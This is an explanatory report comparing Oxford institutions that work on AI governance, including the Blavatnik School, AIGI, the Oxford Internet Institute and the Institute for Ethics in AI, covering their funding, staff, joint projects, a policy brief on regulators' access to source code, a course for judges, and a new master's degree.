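FHI and AIGI are more similar in their funding. The Oxford Martin School provided 60 per cent of FHI's money between 2005 and 2016, and Open Philanthropy later became its most important funder. AIGI has also relied on both, but the two funders made separate awards to each group, and Sandberg does not say that any of FHI's unspent money went to AIGI.

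Ord and Osborne provide some continuity of staff, especially Osborne, who now helps to run AIGI. But most of FHI's researchers went elsewhere. Armstrong co-founded a company, Sandberg joined a new centre for research on the long-term future, and Eric Drexler, another senior researcher, is now at RAND Europe. Trager came to AIGI from outside FHI, and many of AIGI's newer researchers trained in mathematics or computer science.

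The two groups also differ in scope. FHI's staff worked on pandemics, extraterrestrial life and the moral status of digital minds as well as AI, and Bostrom gave them wide freedom to choose their subjects. AIGI concentrates on AI, with projects on technical standards, risk management and international agreements. Its work is much closer to that of Dafoe's team than to FHI's as a whole, and GovAI is already that team's direct successor.

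## How is the School linked to the Oxford Internet Institute and the Institute for Ethics in AI, and how is the work divided?

The School's clearest link to the OII is a joint project on children's safety online, which covers the risks of AI chatbots. Its link to the Institute for Ethics in AI is weaker, and comes mainly from a course for judges that a School professor and an Institute professor directed. The Oxford groups divide their AI work loosely, and several study the same problems and advise governments on them.

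### Joint work with the OII

In February 2026 the School's Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy began a project on how governments can protect children online. The School describes it as a partnership with the OII, supported by a grant from the MacArthur Foundation. Ciaran Martin and Brianna Rosen, who also lead the School's AI security project, run it with Victoria Nash, the OII's former Director.

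Several governments have passed laws on the subject, including California's Senate Bill 243 on companion chatbots, but there is little agreement on which measures work. A strict rule may protect children while restricting other people's freedom, or keep children away from technology that helps them learn. The team plans a pilot tracker, modelled on the School's COVID-19 tracker, to evaluate such policies around the world. It will have to do more than list new laws, because a fall in harm after a law passes could have another cause, such as a company redesigning its product.

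The child safety project is firmer evidence of a tie between two institutions than the AI security project, because the School names the OII itself as a partner but does not name AIGI as one. It is unclear how the School and the OII divide the grant, and the OII may contribute little beyond Nash's time.

The two departments had already shared an event. On 20 May 2025 Liisa-Ly Pakosta, Estonia's Minister of Justice and Digital Affairs, spoke at the School about how governments can keep public trust as they move services online, in a conversation led by Aaron Maniam of the School. The Blavatnik School of Government (2025) and the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) (2025) announced the event in the same words, as a partnership, and the OII says on its *Policy engagement* page that it "co-hosted" the event. The School had a much weaker link to an online seminar series with a contact at the OII,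 where Elias Groll of the School was due to speak on AI and cybersecurity nine days later, according to OxTalks, because a seminar organiser can invite anyone.

Two of the School's academics, Roxana Radu and the trade specialist Emily Jones, work on subjects especially close to the OII's, but neither has a documented OII post. Before joining the School, Radu was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford's Programme in Comparative Media Law and Policy, where she worked on internet regulation and algorithms. Jones took a doctorate in Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations (DPIR) and has taught at the School since 2015, according to Chatham House's *Professor Emily Jones*. Short biographies like these often leave out unpaid or honorary posts, so either could have had a minor role at the OII.

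### The digital trade brief

Jones has a link to the OII through a co-author. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines trade rules that can prevent governments from inspecting software. When the Blavatnik School of Government published the brief in September 2024, Daria Onitiu, one of its eight authors, was a postdoctoral researcher at the OII, where she worked from February 2023 to March 2025 (Oxford Internet Institute, *Dr Daria Onitiu*).

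Onitiu's work at the OII included a project on auditing AI for trustworthiness, which is close to the subject of the brief. Kilic and Onitiu, who both co-wrote the brief, are also named on evidence about the same problem submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, which again lists Onitiu under the OII. Only the School published the brief, so it shows that an OII researcher worked with Jones but not that the OII took part as a department.

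The brief is about source code, the instructions that programmers write and a computer carries out. Some recent trade agreements restrict a government's power to make foreign companies disclose it. Companies have a legitimate reason to want this protection, because a government could demand the code as a condition of entering its market and then pass it to a local competitor.

But the same rule can obstruct a regulator with a good reason to inspect the code. Suppose an employer uses foreign software to rank job applicants, and some rejected applicants complain of discrimination. The regulator can test the software from outside by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. This may reveal a difference but not its cause, and it can miss a fault that appears only in unusual cases. The code could show what information the program uses and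 how.

Jones and colleagues argue that regulators need this access to audit AI systems and check that they comply with the law. Part of the difficulty is that a government may sign a trade agreement before it has decided how to regulate AI, and then find that the law it wants would breach the agreement. An ambiguous clause can also do harm if officials avoid a useful rule because they aren't sure the agreement allows it.

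The brief gives the UK two options: remove the source code provisions from its trade agreements, or revise them to protect trade secrets while letting regulators see the code when they need to. Removal is simpler, but British software companies would presumably lose the same protection abroad. Revision keeps that protection but leads to arguments about which officials may see the code, for what purpose and under what duty of confidence.

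The argument works best for conventional software. Much of a large AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, so an auditor would learn less from the code alone. A regulator might also need the weights, the training data or the chance to test the running model, and a source code clause could block any of these, depending on its wording. If the UK revised its agreements to allow access only to code, regulators could still lack what they need to examine the most capable systems.

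### The Institute for Ethics in AI

The best evidence of contact between the School and the Institute for Ethics in AI is a free online course, *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*, which UNESCO and the University launched in 2026. Its two academic directors were Philippa Webb, Professor of Public International Law at the School, and Ignacio Cofone, who belongs to both the Faculty of Law and the Institute.

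*Exeter College Fellow helps launch global AI training programme for judges* (Exeter College, Oxford, 2026) lists UNESCO's partners in the course as the Faculty of Law, Saïd Business School and the Blavatnik School. *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI* (Faculty of Law, Oxford) names the same three. Neither lists the Institute as a partner, although the college gives it as one of Cofone's two affiliations. The course is good evidence of a formal tie between the School and the Faculty of Law, but the Institute's part in it seems to depend on Cofone.

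The course has six modules and takes about 18 hours. UNESCO pays for it with support from the European Union, and up to 100,000 judges and court professionals in 100 countries can take it. They work through decisions that judges already face, such as whether to admit AI-generated evidence or how far to rely on risk-assessment software, rather than learning to code. One aim is to help judges recognise when a tool has gone from assisting them to making the decision. According to Cherwell's *Oxford and UNESCO launch a free global course on AI*, the University keeps the master files so that staff can update the course. The Oxford partners may therefore have to keep working together.

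Tom Simpson, who co-wrote the 2014 memo on autonomous weapons and works on moral philosophy, trust and military technology, has no documented post at the Institute or the OII. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Tom Simpson* lists his chair at the School, the Alfred Landecker Professorship of Values and Public Policy, and a fellowship at Wolfson College. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which hosts the Institute, lists Jonathan Wolff, an emeritus holder of the same chair, but this connects the School to the Faculty and not specifically to its AI work.

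An older list of fourteen research associates at the Institute for Ethics in AI does not include Simpson, Radu or Jones. The list would omit anyone who joined later or who worked with the Institute without a title.

The Blavatnik School of Government (2026) held a talk on AI regulation in June 2026, in its own building and online, with its own Janina Dill as moderator. Interesting Talks' *AI and Digital Governance* lists the School as host, and neither listing includes another Oxford organiser. The talk could be mistaken for a joint event because the speaker, Matthew Liao of New York University, is a philosopher who worked in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2006 to 2009.

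Liao planned to compare the European Union's AI Act with American regulation by asking what to regulate, why, who should do it, when, where and how. The answers affect one another. For example, a government that regulates by sector may leave the work to its existing health and finance regulators, while one that regulates by level of risk may want a single new body.

The Institute for Ethics in AI appears to be closer to the OII than to the School. Ekaterina Hertog holds a joint post at the Institute and the OII, and Lily Rodel, a research assistant at the Institute, is writing a doctorate at the OII.

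### What each body does

The School is the most practical of the four. It trains officials, and its cyber programme helps governments with digital threats and new technology. The School's Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, which Webb founded with the lawyer Amal Clooney, also builds AI tools. These include a WhatsApp chatbot that helps women and children in Malawi find legal support and a tool that advises judges on fair trials, according to AI Week's *Harnessing AI to Advance Justice* (2026).

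Companies support some of this work. In October 2026 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced a programme with Microsoft and Anthropic for people whose technology widens access to justice, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. In February the School had partnered with Harvey, which makes AI for legal work, to support research and teaching on the responsible use of AI in legal and public institutions. Such partnerships could give researchers early access to the tools that courts and law firms will use. But the School is also studying responsible use with help from companies that want to sell more AI, so its findings will be more convincing if it is free to publish unfavourable ones.

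AIGI concentrates on frontier AI, technical standards and agreements between countries. One of its postdoctoral researchers, Marta Ziosi, works on standards for general-purpose AI. The AI Standards Hub describes Ziosi as a vice-chair in the working group on identifying and assessing risks for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. This work is closer to engineering than most of the School's work because it involves deciding which tests a model must take and which results would count as dangerous. Ziosi was previously a research assistant at the OII.

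The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) studies how digital technology affects people, markets and the law, often with large amounts of data. In July 2026 it reported research with Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute on AI tools that write, edit or add context to social media posts. The researchers found that the tools can introduce hidden biases, which then spread through online networks and influence public opinion. OII academics Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis* that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of existential risks from their own technology.

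The Institute for Ethics in AI takes medical ethics as its model. Philosophers contributed a great deal to that field about forty years ago, and *About the Institute* says the Institute hopes to do the same for AI. David Storrs-Fox, a research fellow there, studies groups made up of people and AI agents, including what moral responsibility such a group might bear. This question matters to a government department that uses AI to help decide benefit claims, although the department would also need to know what the law requires. The Institute also has lawyers and computer scientists, and its public events cover much more than philosophy. It held its first summit on AI and human rights on 5 October 2026.

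### Where the work overlaps

The School and the Institute for Ethics in AI are probably closest on the subject of human rights. The day after the summit, the United Nations Human Rights Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. In it, the Council affirms that international law applies to the design and use of AI, and asks states to consider human rights when they write their own rules. In the Institute's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany, a fellow there, welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

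Webb or a colleague at the School could also have written this legal analysis, but there is some difference of emphasis. The School's justice researchers build and test tools for courts, and Webb (2026), in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?*, argues that developers should involve communities from the start if they want their tools to last. Shany's article is about the rules states should adopt. A judge deciding whether to use a new tool would need both kinds of advice.

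More of the groups work on AI security. The School studies how to protect model weights, AIGI runs a technical governance programme, and Onitiu's research at the OII includes the safety and security of general-purpose AI. In military ethics, Mariarosaria Taddeo of the OII has lectured on AI in national defence at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. Her subject is close to Simpson's, and neither of them works in the Institute for Ethics in AI.

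Advising governments is the area of work that is hardest to assign to one body. The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) has a research programme called "AI, Government & Policy", with funding from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, that studies how states regulate AI and how they could use it in public services. One might reasonably expect to find this programme at the School. The OII also teaches executive courses for leaders from government and civil society, and once ran an invitation-only course for policy leaders with support from Google. The Institute for Ethics in AI also advertises executive education in ethical AI leadership.

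A public roundtable on AI governance in China, held at the School in May 2026, brought two of these groups together. Two professors from Tsinghua University joined Webb and Robert Trager. Webb was to present the AI Justice Atlas, a project of the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, and Trager's expertise was in international governance. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Public Roundtable on AI Governance in China* (2026) introduces Trager by his posts at AIGI and GovAI and leaves out his fellowship at the School. This omission is slightly better evidence that the fellowship has become inactive than his absence from the School's topic page, because the School was introducing him at its own event, although he may have supplied a short biography himself.

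### The new master's degree

The University's new MSc in Law, Governance and AI is run by the Faculty of Law and the Department of Politics and International Relations (DPIR), without the School. This suggests that the School is not Oxford's main centre for training officials in AI governance, since such a centre would be an obvious partner in the degree. In *Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc*, the Faculty of Law names Rebecca Williams (Law) and Ben Ansell (DPIR) as directors and says it expects the first students in 2027–28.

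The arrangement formally ties two departments, which will have equal representation on a committee that oversees admissions, teaching and assessment, according to the Faculty's *MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence*. The committee would still have to run the degree if Williams or Ansell left.

Students will take one stream on law and governance and another on computational methods, including machine learning and large language models. They will then work in teams to build an AI or computational response to a real problem, such as poor access to justice. The degree lasts 12 months, full-time and in person, and applicants won't need a law degree. The Faculty hopes to attract civil servants, regulators and public sector leaders, who would also be well suited to studying at the School.

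The Faculty does not name the School as a partner, and the biographies of the ten advisory board members do not mention the School. This may be because Law already teaches a course with computer science, which grew out of a research project on AI and English law. Several board members have helped with the course or the project. Ansell directs a centre for social science methods, so DPIR can supply much of the teaching on data. The School may also have preferred to put its effort elsewhere. The School and Law had just made the UNESCO course together, so bad relations between them are an unlikely reason.

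The School's own degrees are more general and none has AI in its title, but its students do work on AI within them. Lorna Enow, a Master of Public Policy student, wrote in February 2026 about whether democracies can keep pace with AI without weakening oversight. Jan Króliński, who took the same degree, has examined Poland's decision to create a new central authority to enforce the EU's AI Act. A general degree like this may be better for an official who expects to move between health, tax and technology policy, but one who wants to spend the year learning how AI systems work would probably choose the new MSc.

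In August 2026, the School announced "Leading AI through co-creation", an executive programme for senior leaders without a technical background. It teaches them to develop AI systems through co-creation, which usually means designing a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Webb similarly argues for involving communities early. The programme suits managers who have to commission an AI system and judge whether it is working, while the MSc is for people who want to help build one or write the rules for it.

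School staff could still be involved in the MSc, since Law and DPIR will confirm its electives each year, though at present they plan to choose electives only from their own courses.
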